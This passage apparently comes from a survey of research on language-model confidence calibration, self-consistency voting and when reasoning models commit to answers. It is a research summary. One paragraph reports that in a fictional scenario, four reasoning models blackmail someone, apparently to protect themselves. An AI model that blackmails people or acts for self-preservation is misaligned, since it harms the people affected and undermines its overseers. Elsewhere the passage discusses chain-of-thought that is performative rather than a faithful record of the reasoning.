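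Some of the agreement among repeated votes came from the options' positions in the list rather than their content. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1-mini's majority answer had the same content in every order on only 35% of the questions. Both GPT models chose option D too rarely, whatever it contained.

Ding did find agreement useful for deciding how many samples to draw. A rule that stopped sampling once the answers converged used 60% fewer samples without making more errors.

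Ding's study did not cover models trained to reason at length. One might expect reasoning to make errors more varied, since a long chain of thought has more places to go wrong. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found the opposite. The main comparison used Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with thinking mode on and off, so the model was otherwise identical. Each answered problems from five benchmarks eight times. For each problem, Althoubi computed the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers are the same:

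collision = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong samples, nₐ is the number that give the wrong answer a, and the sum runs over the different wrong answers. Suppose the four samples naming a bad deployment in the server example were right. The 16 wrong samples then split 14 and 2, so the collision probability is (14 × 13 + 2 × 1)/(16 × 15), or 0.77. If the same 16 had been spread over eight causes, two samples each, the probability would be 0.07, and the right answer would have won the vote with its four samples.

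Thinking raised the collision probability in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.13. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA. Thinking also makes models more accurate, so the two modes make their mistakes on different problems. When Althoubi kept only the problems where both modes made at least two mistakes, the probability still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems left.

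Reasoning leaves fewer errors, and samples disagree less on the problems that models still get wrong, but this did not make voting less useful overall. In the same comparisons, reasoning reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right from 37% to 14%, and the spread of wrong answers matters much only on those problems. On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight removed about a quarter of the errors in both reasoning and non-reasoning models. When most samples were wrong, the vote still picked the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others, but that difference could be chance.

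### Adding stated confidence

A model can also simply say how confident it is. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared this stated confidence with agreement, and then averaged the two:

combined score = ½ × SC + ½ × (average stated confidence of the samples that gave the majority answer)

They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on 17 tasks. The table gives each score's AUROC, which measures how well the score ranks answers, not how well calibrated it is.

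| Score | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 sample | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, 8 samples | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, 2 samples | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement, 8 samples | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined, 2 samples | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined, 8 samples | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Combining agreement with stated confidence worked better with two samples than either signal alone did with eight. With two samples, agreement can only be 1 or ½, so it can't rank the many questions on which both samples agree. Stated confidence can separate those questions, and disagreement reveals some of the wrong answers that the model states confidently. If both samples name the database as the cause, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.7, the combined score is 0.90. If they name different causes, each with a confidence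 of 0.9, the score is 0.70. As the number of samples grew, the two signals ranked the questions more similarly, which fits the smaller gains from further sampling.

Althoubi used confidence scores to choose which answer to give, whereas Del and colleagues used them to decide which answers to trust. Althoubi weighted each vote by signs of confidence such as token probabilities, hedging words or response length. None of the 280 combinations of method, benchmark and model was significantly more accurate than a plain vote, and the weighted vote chose the same answer as the plain vote 98.5% of the time. This is compatible with Del and colleagues' results, because a confidence score can be good at flagging doubtful answers even if weighting votes by it almost never changes which answer is chosen.

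### Rating each rival separately

Counting a model's answers includes only the rivals it happens to give. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) have the model produce plausible alternatives, called distractors, and rate each one.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin observe that a model often becomes more confident in a claim just because someone has put it forward. A model that lacks information about a person's birth year might give 60% confidence to 1980 when asked about 1980, and 60% to 1990 when asked about 1990. They assume that this suggestibility inflates all the rival answers to a question by about the same factor. If the model's underlying confidences add up to one, the stated ones add up to that factor, so dividing each stated confidence by their total removes the inflation.

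Suppose a model, asked about each answer separately, rates its own answer at 0.9 and two rivals at 0.6 and 0.5. The ratings add up to 2.0, and dividing 0.9 by that total lowers the confidence in the original answer to 0.45.

The simple sum goes wrong if two rivals are the same answer in different words, or if a rival is compatible with the original answer. The full formula therefore gives each rival two weights:

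confidence = f(c₀) / max(1, f(c₀) + Σ f(c) × w_unique(c) × w_contra(c))

Here f is the model's rating, c₀ is the original answer, and the sum runs over the rivals c. The weights come from a small separate model that estimates whether one statement entails or contradicts another:

w_unique(c) = 1 / Σ P(c′ entails c)

w_contra(c) = ½ × [P(c₀ contradicts c) + P(c contradicts c₀)]

The sum in w_unique runs over all the rivals, including c itself. If the two rivals in the example mean the same thing, each gets a weight of ½, so together they add 0.55 to the total instead of 1.1, and the confidence is 0.9/1.45, or 0.62. If they differ in meaning but the second is fully compatible with the original answer, its w_contra is zero and the confidence is 0.9/1.5, or 0.60. The "max" prevents the division from raising a rating when the model gives all the rivals low ratings. With rivals rated 0.05 and 0.02,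 the answer stays at 0.9.

The model has to rate each candidate separately, because if it sees them all together it can make its numbers add up to 100%, which hides the inconsistency that the method relies on. Wang and Stengel-Eskin also tested a prompt that asks for several guesses and their probabilities in one response. Compared with rating the answer alone, it lowered calibration error in three of the six models in their main tables and raised it in the other three. These two approaches also expressed confidence differently, so the list isn't the only possible cause of the changes, but listing rivals didn't reliably improve calibration.

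The complete method, DINCO, averages the normalised rating with self-consistency. An answer with a normalised rating of 0.45 and a 0.70 share of the samples would get 0.575. The table shows results on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. Self-consistency and DINCO used about ten calls to the model per question.

| Method | Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA: ECE | AUROC | GPT-4.1, SimpleQA: ECE | AUROC |
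|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of the answer alone | 0.240 | 0.817 | 0.547 | 0.644 |
| Self-consistency | 0.236 | 0.785 | 0.220 | 0.750 |
| Normalised rating | 0.171 | 0.853 | 0.164 | 0.729 |
| DINCO | 0.097 | 0.879 | 0.089 | 0.786 |

On average, DINCO's calibration error was 0.077 lower than the best existing method's on TriviaQA and 0.092 lower on SimpleQA. With Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, self-consistency did not match DINCO even with 100 samples.

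Without the weights, the normalised rating's error for Qwen3-8B rose from 0.171 to 0.358, which is worse than not normalising at all. The method also works less well when the model's token probabilities are unavailable. In that case, GPT-4.1's calibration error was 0.161, still better than with self-consistency, but its AUROC was 0.605, below self-consistency's 0.750.

In this method, a rival affects the conclusion's confidence because software includes the rival's rating in the sum. But the method does not weigh the rivals on evidence. The model rates the plausibility of each claim in isolation, and the method keeps the original answer even when a rival gets a higher rating. This is common, and on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, the answer Qwen3-8B was most likely to write was also its highest-rated answer in only 592 cases.

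### Does longer reasoning help?

A reasoning model may bring up rival answers on its own. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, tested whether this makes its stated confidence more accurate. They compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets. The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons, including some where they answered fewer questions correctly.

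To find out why, the researchers edited the reasoning of one model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and had it state its answer and confidence again. In one version, GPT-4.1 removed hedging phrases such as "maybe". In another, it removed the alternatives, revisions and backtracking, and kept only the parts that directly supported the final answer. These are the results on TriviaQA:

| Reasoning text | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
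|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the model's reasoning about its confidence | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without hedging phrases | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| No reasoning | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the alternatives made the model about as badly calibrated as it was with no reasoning, but hardly changed its accuracy. This is close to a causal test, and it suggests that the alternatives in the text affected the model's confidence but rarely its answer.

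The edit left the model reading a one-sided argument for its own answer, and it may have become more confident partly because the text sounded more certain. Removing only the hedging phrases also raised the calibration error a good deal. But the model got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones without the hedges, and worse without the alternatives, so the alternatives probably carried some information about which answers were wrong. The edit also removed self-checks along with the alternatives, so the experiment can't show how much the alternatives contributed.

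Non-reasoning models improved too when the prompt contained three examples of this kind of reasoning. GLM-4-32B's calibration error on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029.

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, reached a conclusion that sounds like the opposite. They took 300 statements from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which labels many of its findings as low, medium, high or very high confidence. They hid the labels and asked models to predict them. They then varied how many tokens Gemini 2.5 Flash could use for thinking, from none to 24,576.

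Accuracy was 41.7% without thinking and peaked at 45.0% with a small thinking budget, a gain of ten statements that could easily be chance. It then fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% with the largest budget. Thinking also made the model overestimate the scientists' confidence more. Its predicted labels were on average 6% too high without thinking and 21.3% too high with 384 tokens. When the model predicted expert ratings of whether substances cause cancer, thinking raised its average overestimate from 15.6% to 35.6%.

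Much of the conflict comes from the two papers measuring different things. Yoon and colleagues asked models how confident they were in their own answers, while Lacombe and colleagues asked Gemini how confident climate scientists were in a statement. If Gemini predicts "high" for a statement that the scientists labelled "medium", it has overestimated their confidence, but it may be unsure of its own prediction. Lacombe and colleagues didn't ask how sure it was. A longer chain of thought might raise the predicted label by gathering more reasons to believe the statement, without making the model any surer that the label is correct.

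The two papers also make different comparisons. Yoon and colleagues mainly compared models that reason at length with models that don't, while Lacombe and colleagues varied how much a single reasoning model could think. When Yoon and colleagues made reasoning models continue by adding the word "Wait" at the end of their reasoning, calibration did not reliably improve, so the two papers roughly agree on the value of extra length.

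The task may matter too. In Feng and colleagues' medical cases, thinking mode raised the calibration error of models' confidence in their own diagnoses because it led them to answer before they had sufficient evidence. The choice of measure therefore can't explain every case in which reasoning harms calibration. The model could also matter, since Lacombe and colleagues varied the budget only for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A direct test would be to ask the same model for a probability for each of the four labels at each budget, then compare those probabilities with the scientists' labels.

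Access to a search engine raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on the climate statements from 45.0% to 88.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that finding evidence matters more than reasoning longer. But the IPCC reports are online, with the confidence labels printed after the statements, so the model may sometimes have found the label rather than evidence for it.

### Looking for bugs and judging someone else's answer

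Researchers have also tried to make models' confidence more accurate by changing how they ask for it. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 programming tasks. A second agent, built on the same model, then read the proposed code and estimated the probability that it was correct. It could inspect the files but not run tests. The reviewers were far too optimistic. On average, GPT-5.2-Codex estimated a 73% chance of success when 35% of its solutions worked, Gemini 3 Pro 77% when 22% worked, and Claude Opus 4.5 61% when 27% worked.

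In another version, the reviewer had to search for bugs before giving its estimate, which amounts to looking for evidence for the rival hypothesis that the code is wrong. Calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. The longer review cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

A reviewer that simply became more pessimistic about everything would also have improved, because most of the solutions failed. To check for this, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the estimates fell for working and failing code:

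| Model | Fall for working code | Fall for failing code | AUROC, ordinary review → bug search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 → 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 → 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 → 0.64 |

For GPT, the instruction lowered all the estimates by about the same amount and did not help identify the failures. Platt scaling, a standard correction that fits a curve to known outcomes, reduced the calibration error of GPT's ordinary reviews to 0.01 without anyone looking at the code again, but an estimate of 35% for every task would have done about as well.

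Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more for code that failed than for code that passed, as a reviewer should if it is finding real faults. With only 100 tasks, neither difference was statistically significant. One case, a proposed change to the OpenLibrary website that failed, shows how searching for bugs can help. The change added a missing identifier to a list of fields to fetch, and the ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out of its output, and gave the change a 25% chance.

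In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested a simpler change of framing that requires no search. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and presented each of the four options in turn as the answer, sometimes as the model's own earlier reply and sometimes as part of the user's message. The model then rated how likely that answer was to be correct.

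Six open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families were more confident in an answer when it appeared to be their own. The difference averaged 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers asked for the rating. Moving the answer to the user's message lowered the average calibration error by 0.10 to 0.26. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern, with improvements of 0.08 to 0.11. Deference to the user should have had the opposite effect, making the models more confident in the user's answer. The prompt wording also changed slightly, from "your answer" to "the answer" in one version, so ownership may not explain the whole difference.

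Here too, lower confidence was almost certain to improve calibration. The models rated all four options for each question, so only 25% of the answers they rated were correct, but their average ratings were well above that.

Better calibration does not by itself show that a model has evaluated any rival. Moving an answer from one message to another gives the model no new evidence and no instruction to compare the options. If a model did compare the four options, its ratings should add up to about 100%. Averaged over the six models, the ratings added up to between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared to be the model's own, depending on the rating method. Calibration was better when the answers came from the user, but the totals were still between 135% and 243%.

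## When a model settles on its answer during reasoning

When Yoon and colleagues cut the alternatives out of a model's reasoning, its confidence changed but its answers rarely did. This may be because the model had already settled on most answers before it wrote about the alternatives. The commitment point is the place in a chain of thought after which the model's answer no longer changes. An alternative can change the answer only if it comes up before this point, though a later one may still change the model's confidence.

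The wording of a chain of thought is a poor guide to the commitment point. A model can write "wait, let me check the network" when nothing it writes next will change its answer. Researchers therefore use four other methods:

| Method | What researchers do | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | Cut the reasoning off partway and make the model answer at once | The answer the model would give if it stopped there | An answer the model would reach only by continuing |
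| Probe | Train a small program to predict the final answer from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token | Whether information about the answer is present | Whether the model uses that information |
| Altered step | Delete or change part of the reasoning, then ask for the answer | Whether the answer depends on that text | Text whose content also appears elsewhere |
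| Resampling | Have the model continue many times from a chosen sentence | How that sentence affects where the reasoning ends | Content that the model writes again later |

None of these methods changes the evidence about a named rival, which is a more direct test of whether the model weighed it.

### How much one sentence matters

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, turned resampling into a measure of a sentence's importance. For a sentence Sᵢ, it works as follows:

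1. Keep the reasoning up to and including Sᵢ, have the model finish it 100 times, and record the answers, A.
2. Cut the reasoning just before Sᵢ and have the model finish it another 100 times. Each time, the model writes some sentence Tᵢ where Sᵢ used to be.
3. Keep only the runs in which Tᵢ differs in meaning from Sᵢ, and record their answers, A′.
4. Compare the two sets of answers.

The formula for the comparison is

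importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

where ≉ means "differs in meaning from". D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) × log( P(a) / Q(a) )

Suppose a model diagnosing the failed server writes, "The errors follow the traffic, so I should look at the database." With that sentence in place, the model blames the database in 80% of continuations and the deployment in 20%. With a different sentence there, it blames the database in 40% and the deployment in 60%. The original sentence's importance is 0.4 × log(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × log(0.6/0.2), or about 0.38 using natural logarithms. The importance would be zero if the split were 80 to 20 with either sentence.

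Bogdan and colleagues applied this to 20 responses by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B to ten mathematics problems that the model solved only some of the time. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered earlier work mattered more than those that recalled facts or carried out calculations. With forced answers, however, calculations produced the largest changes.

One problem, finding the number of binary digits in the hexadecimal number 66666, shows why the two methods disagree. The model first reasons that five hexadecimal digits make 20 binary digits, which is one too many because the first 6 is 110 in binary, not 0110. In its thirteenth sentence, the model starts converting the number to decimal instead, and its chance of ending with the right answer rises sharply. If forced to answer at that sentence, the model is still wrong every time, because it hasn't done the conversion yet.

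### Recall questions and multi-step questions

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared what a model's activations reveal about its answer with what its text does. They tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux and GPQA-Diamond. Most MMLU-Redux questions require only recall, while the science questions in GPQA-Diamond take several steps.

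The researchers predicted the model's final choice at each point in its reasoning using a probe, a forced answer and a text monitor. The monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the reasoning so far and named the answer the model had indicated, or replied "N/A" if there was none. Probes that used activations from a single token did little better than chance, so the researchers used a type that combines activations from all the text so far.

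On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answer were highly accurate from the start, while the monitor caught up later. On the harder questions, all three started near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues summarise this as the difference between how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rise. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so a sizeable gap remained on the harder questions.

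Reasoning has been called performative when a model is already confident internally but keeps writing as if it were still working out the answer. Asked what "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 went through all four options three times, while the probe gave one option a probability above 90% throughout. Part of the gap between the probe and the monitor comes from the monitor's instructions. A model can recall a fact before writing anything, but the monitor had to wait until the text indicated an answer. An early answer also doesn't mean the model ignored the other options, since it may have compared them internally.

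The researchers then looked at backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations. They write in the abstract that these behaviours occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts in belief, but their data support a weaker claim. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses to recall questions, the probe's confidence never fell below 90%. These responses had 2.0 instances of the behaviours per 100 steps, compared with 4.5 in the others. The behaviours were about twice as common when the model was less certain, but they also occurred when it was confident throughout.

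The timing was even less consistent. On recall questions, DeepSeek-R1 was twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a shift in the probe as at other times. This pattern did not appear on the harder questions, and in GPT-OSS the written reconsideration tended to come before the shift. The results also depended on the length of the window and how large a shift had to be to count.

A probe's prediction can change even after it reaches high confidence. On a question about Python, the probe reached 90% confidence in an answer based on Python 2 rules. At step 38, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that the question was about Python 3, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to another answer.

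Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, using nine models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. They used the logit lens, which applies a model's output layer to its intermediate activations. At each reasoning step, they checked whether the correct answer had an internal probability above 0.3 and whether it had appeared in the text. The two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. In 58.0% of the mismatches, the internal probability had stopped changing but the model was still writing. Replacing the text at such steps changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

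Agreement varied much more between tasks than between models. It ranged from 91% for Llama 3.1 8B on a set of logic problems to 4% for Qwen2.5-32B on a set of planning problems. Agreement tended to be lower where a chain of thought improved accuracy more, so a mismatch in timing doesn't mean the reasoning was useless. Because this method tracks only the correct answer, it can't detect when a model settles on a wrong one.

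### The jump to a stable answer

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used forced answers to see whether a model settles gradually or suddenly. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on mathematics, logic puzzles and science questions. After every sentence, they closed the reasoning, forced an answer, and recorded the probability pᵢ of the model's top choice. The commitment boundary i* is the sentence with the largest rise:

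Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

i* = the i with the largest Δᵢ

Every chain of thought has a largest rise in confidence, so finding one is little evidence of a sudden change. The evidence comes from how large that rise is. In gpt-oss-20b's answers to one set of mathematics problems, it was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Across all the models and tasks, confidence also stayed high after the boundary.

The boundary's position depended mainly on the model. Gemma reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. These figures exclude problems the models could answer correctly without reasoning, so simple recall doesn't explain the early boundaries.

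Models often switched answers before the boundary. In many of gpt-oss-20b's responses, the model at some point gave a confident forced answer that it later abandoned. These responses were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer. When the model attempted the same problem again, it mostly considered the same intermediate answers, as one would expect if they were real alternatives suggested by the problem.

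To test whether the later text mattered, the researchers raised or lowered some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on competition problems by a small whole number. Changing 20% of the numbers after the boundary left the answer the same in 95% of cases, while changing 20% of those up to the boundary left it the same in only 61%. When they changed half the numbers, the shares fell to 72% and 27%.

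The comparison isn't quite even, because the model could still read the intact earlier reasoning when the researchers changed the later numbers. When they changed the earlier numbers, they also removed everything after the boundary, so there was no later text that might correct the error. And although 72% of the answers stayed the same when half of the later numbers were wrong, the rest changed, so the model was still using that text to some extent.

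Scalena and colleagues warn against treating text after the commitment point as useless, since it may help set the model's confidence. Yoon and colleagues' results fit that suggestion. Developers who train models to write less after the commitment point could therefore lose an effect that accuracy scores don't measure.

Agents choosing their next action also settle about halfway through their reasoning. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that the forced choice of action stopped changing at a median of 49% of the way through, after an average of six switches. When the text also stated a choice, the forced choice had nearly always stabilized first, typically 523 tokens earlier.

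According to *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images, settled on the wrong option after the midpoint of its reasoning in about two thirds of its errors. In the other 33.8%, it had settled on the wrong option by the midpoint.

### Checks that confirm the answer

Researchers can also count how often a written answer changes. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) did this in *First Try Matters* for eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. They used 3,427 responses from each model to problems from five mathematics benchmarks. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, read each chain of thought and marked every line that reached a possible final answer. People checked 426 of these marks and judged 94% correct.

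A reflection is the text between one candidate answer and the next. It is confirming if a right answer stays right or a wrong answer stays the same, and correcting if a wrong answer becomes right. Over 90% of reflections were confirming, and in most models fewer than 2% were correcting. Text after the first candidate answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

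Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, found the same pattern in three 32-billion-parameter models. Between 84% and 89% of the models' responses contained only one distinct answer, which the model proposed about five to nine times on average before stopping.

A high confirmation rate doesn't prove that a model isn't really checking its answers, because a check of a correct answer should usually confirm it. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 problems right at the first attempt and checks each answer five times. A perfect checker would correct the five wrong answers on the first check and confirm everything after that, so five of its 500 checks, or 1%, would be corrections. A checker that approved every answer without examining it would have a confirmation rate of 100% instead of 99%. The difference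 in final accuracy would be larger, with 100% for the perfect checker and 95% for the other.

The share of wrong first answers that the model fixes is therefore a more informative measure. If a model's first answers are 80% right and reflection adds 3.5 points, it has fixed a net 17.5% of its mistakes. This checking is far from perfect, but it helps much more than one would conclude from the 2% figure. In some of the failed checks, the model may also have made a real attempt but misread the problem the same way again.

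The models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, even though they had more mistakes to find on the hard ones. Reflection may be more useful as training data than as a check on answers. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on responses cut off after either the first or the sixth candidate answer, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Training on the longer responses raised accuracy by about four points, almost entirely because the models' first answers were better.

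Cheng and colleagues tested what makes a model keep checking its answer. They had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9 after each proposed answer, and computed the average difference in activations between high and low ratings. They added this difference to the model's activations as it reasoned, a technique called steering. Steering towards high confidence, starting midway through the reasoning, led to about four fewer repeated answers and 1,300 fewer tokens on average. Steering towards low confidence led to more of both. The checking therefore depends on something like confidence and isn't just a habit of phrasing. Accuracy hardly changed, so the model had rarely needed the checks it skipped.

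### Steps that leave the answer unchanged

A stricter way to test a check is to put an error in the earlier reasoning and see whether the model catches it. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, included this in their True-Thinking Score, which estimates how much each step affects the model's answer. They alter a step by making small random changes to its numbers, then measure the probability of the model's original answer under four conditions:

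necessity = P(answer | earlier text intact, step intact) − P(answer | earlier text intact, step altered)

sufficiency = P(answer | earlier text altered, step intact) − P(answer | earlier text altered, step altered)

True-Thinking Score = ½ × ( |necessity| + |sufficiency| )

Suppose altering a step lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.94 when the earlier text is intact, but from 0.60 to 0.20 when the earlier text contains errors. Necessity is 0.01, sufficiency is 0.40 and the score is 0.205. Judged by necessity alone, the step would seem unimportant, although it can correct the answer when the earlier reasoning is wrong.

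Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if altering it changes the probability by half a percentage point or less on average (a score of 0.005 or less). On the MATH competition problems, nearly 30% of steps in Nemotron3-Super-120B were decorative, compared with about 35% in Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 60% in Qwen3.6-35B. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations, but some were self-checks.

Decorative steps were mixed in with influential ones, and later steps tended to score higher than earlier ones, which is hard to reconcile with a single boundary after which no step matters. But the two studies measure different things. Zhao and colleagues also test each step with errors in the earlier text, where a late check can restore the right answer even if the model would not otherwise have needed it.

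In some cases, the self-check was correct, but the model still gave the wrong answer that the altered earlier text pointed to. Zhao and colleagues used steering to make the model act on these checks. They subtracted the average activations for low-scoring steps from the average for high-scoring steps, then added the difference to the activations for the self-check at one layer. At the most effective layer, this recovered the right answer in about 51% of cases.

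Steering makes a model rely more on a step, whether or not the step is right. In another test, the researchers steered models towards steps containing errors that the models had previously ignored. For a Qwen-based model on MATH, this turned 49.8% of right answers into wrong ones, compared with 2.0% for a random change of the same size. The effect was weaker in a Llama-based model, where the figures were 14.0% and 5.0%. A useful intervention would also have to distinguish good checks from bad ones.

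### Redundant and recurring steps

Testing reasoning steps one at a time can make important information look useless. Suppose a model diagnosing the server writes "the database is at full load" twice. Deleting either sentence leaves the diagnosis unchanged because the other remains, so each looks unnecessary. Deleting both might change the diagnosis.

The sufficiency half of the True-Thinking Score partly addresses this by damaging the earlier copy. Zhao and colleagues also removed many steps at once. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy on MATH when they deleted the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but lost accuracy quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring ones. This is better evidence than any single step's score that the low-scoring steps were dispensable.

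Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, found a clear case of redundancy in simple addition, where the model has to carry a 1 to the next column when a column of digits adds up to ten or more. Preventing Olmo-3-7B-Instruct from reading the sentence in which it added the carry did little more damage than hiding a random sentence. When Dalton also hid the sentence before it, where the model had usually worked out the carry, accuracy fell from 92.9% to 53.6%. Hiding random pairs of sentences lowered it only to 78.6%. Hiding the carry sentences also disrupted other digits, so losing the carry may not explain the whole drop.

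A model can also rewrite what researchers remove. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore resampled repeatedly until a sentence's content stayed out of the rest of the reasoning. Their stricter measure replaces the condition on one sentence with a condition on all the later ones:

importance++(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ]

Both measures were applied to four reasoning models in a fictional scenario where the model can blackmail someone, apparently to protect itself. Under the original measure, all types of sentence had about the same effect. Under the stricter one, sentences that planned the blackmail had a noticeably larger effect than others, while statements about self-preservation had almost none (0.001 to 0.003). The models' stated motive was therefore a poor guide to what led to the decision.

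Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into the model's reasoning. Sentences written by hand or taken from other responses had little effect on the decision. Sentences that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating the blackmail. Studies that edit reasoning by hand may therefore underestimate how much the reasoning affects the decision, since the model may ignore text that doesn't fit the context.

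### Evidence for late commitment

Dalton's addition experiment also provides evidence against early commitment. It tested three versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, taken from successive stages of training, on sums with four- and six-digit numbers. The experiment forced each version to answer at many points in 231 worked solutions. The models often answered correctly before any reasoning, did much worse once reasoning began, and recovered only near the end.

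Dalton counted a model as committed from the first point after which every forced answer was correct. Halfway through the reasoning, the model had committed in 0% to 18.8% of cases, depending on which version wrote the solution and which one answered. By 80% of the way through, it had committed in at most 44.4%. A correct answer at the start, whether from a forced answer or a probe, therefore does not prove that the model has settled on it.

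The standard is strict because a model that settles on a wrong sum never counts as committed. A model interrupted in the middle of a column may also give a partial result even if it would have finished correctly. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct is a small model that writes short worked solutions, so these figures may not apply to large models trained to reason at length.

Interrupting a model can make commitment look later than it is, as it may have done here, but it can also make it look earlier. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) separates two probabilities:

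πₜ = P(the answer forced at step t is correct)

Φₜ = P(the final answer will be correct, given the text up to step t)

π and Φ are equal when the reasoning ends, but can differ widely before that. In the hexadecimal problem, π was zero at the thirteenth sentence although Φ had already risen sharply. A model can also give a firm answer when stopped and still change it if allowed to continue.

In an experiment reported in *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026), researchers took one response to each of 24 problems per model, cut the reasoning at every tenth of its length, and let the model continue 16 times from each cut. They recorded the share of continuations that ended in the original answer. For gpt-oss-20b, the median share first reached 90% after 80% of the reasoning. For the other two models, it did so after 40% to 70%, depending on the set of problems. In Scalena and colleagues' experiments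 with forced answers, gpt-oss-20b reached its boundary at 43% to 68%. The problems were different, so the difference in method may not account for the whole gap.

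## Testing whether a rejected alternative affected the conclusion

Researchers can test whether a model could have chosen a hypothesis it rejected by changing the evidence about that hypothesis and asking the question again in a fresh conversation. Resampling or removing reasoning steps gives a more ambiguous result, because the edit can make the transcript inconsistent. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) points out that when an edited step changes the answer, the model may just be responding to that inconsistency.

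### Supplying the missing fact

A model that explains why it rejected an option often names something the option lacks. Rastogi (2026) tests such explanations in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* by adding the missing fact and checking whether the model now chooses the option it had rejected.

One question asks which film's director died later, that of *The Hole* (1960) or that of *Nootrukku Nooru*. The model sees short profiles of six films. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose *Nootrukku Nooru*. When asked what it had ruled out, it named *The Hole in the Wall*, a film from 1921, because the profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi then repeated the question with five versions of the profiles:

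| Edited profile | Added sentence | Llama's new choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
| *The Hole in the Wall* (rejected) | The director died in 2010 | *The Hole in the Wall* |
| *The Hole in the Wall* (rejected) | The film was a season of Chile's second football division | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
| *The Subterraneans* (never mentioned) | The director died in 2010 | *Nootrukku Nooru* |
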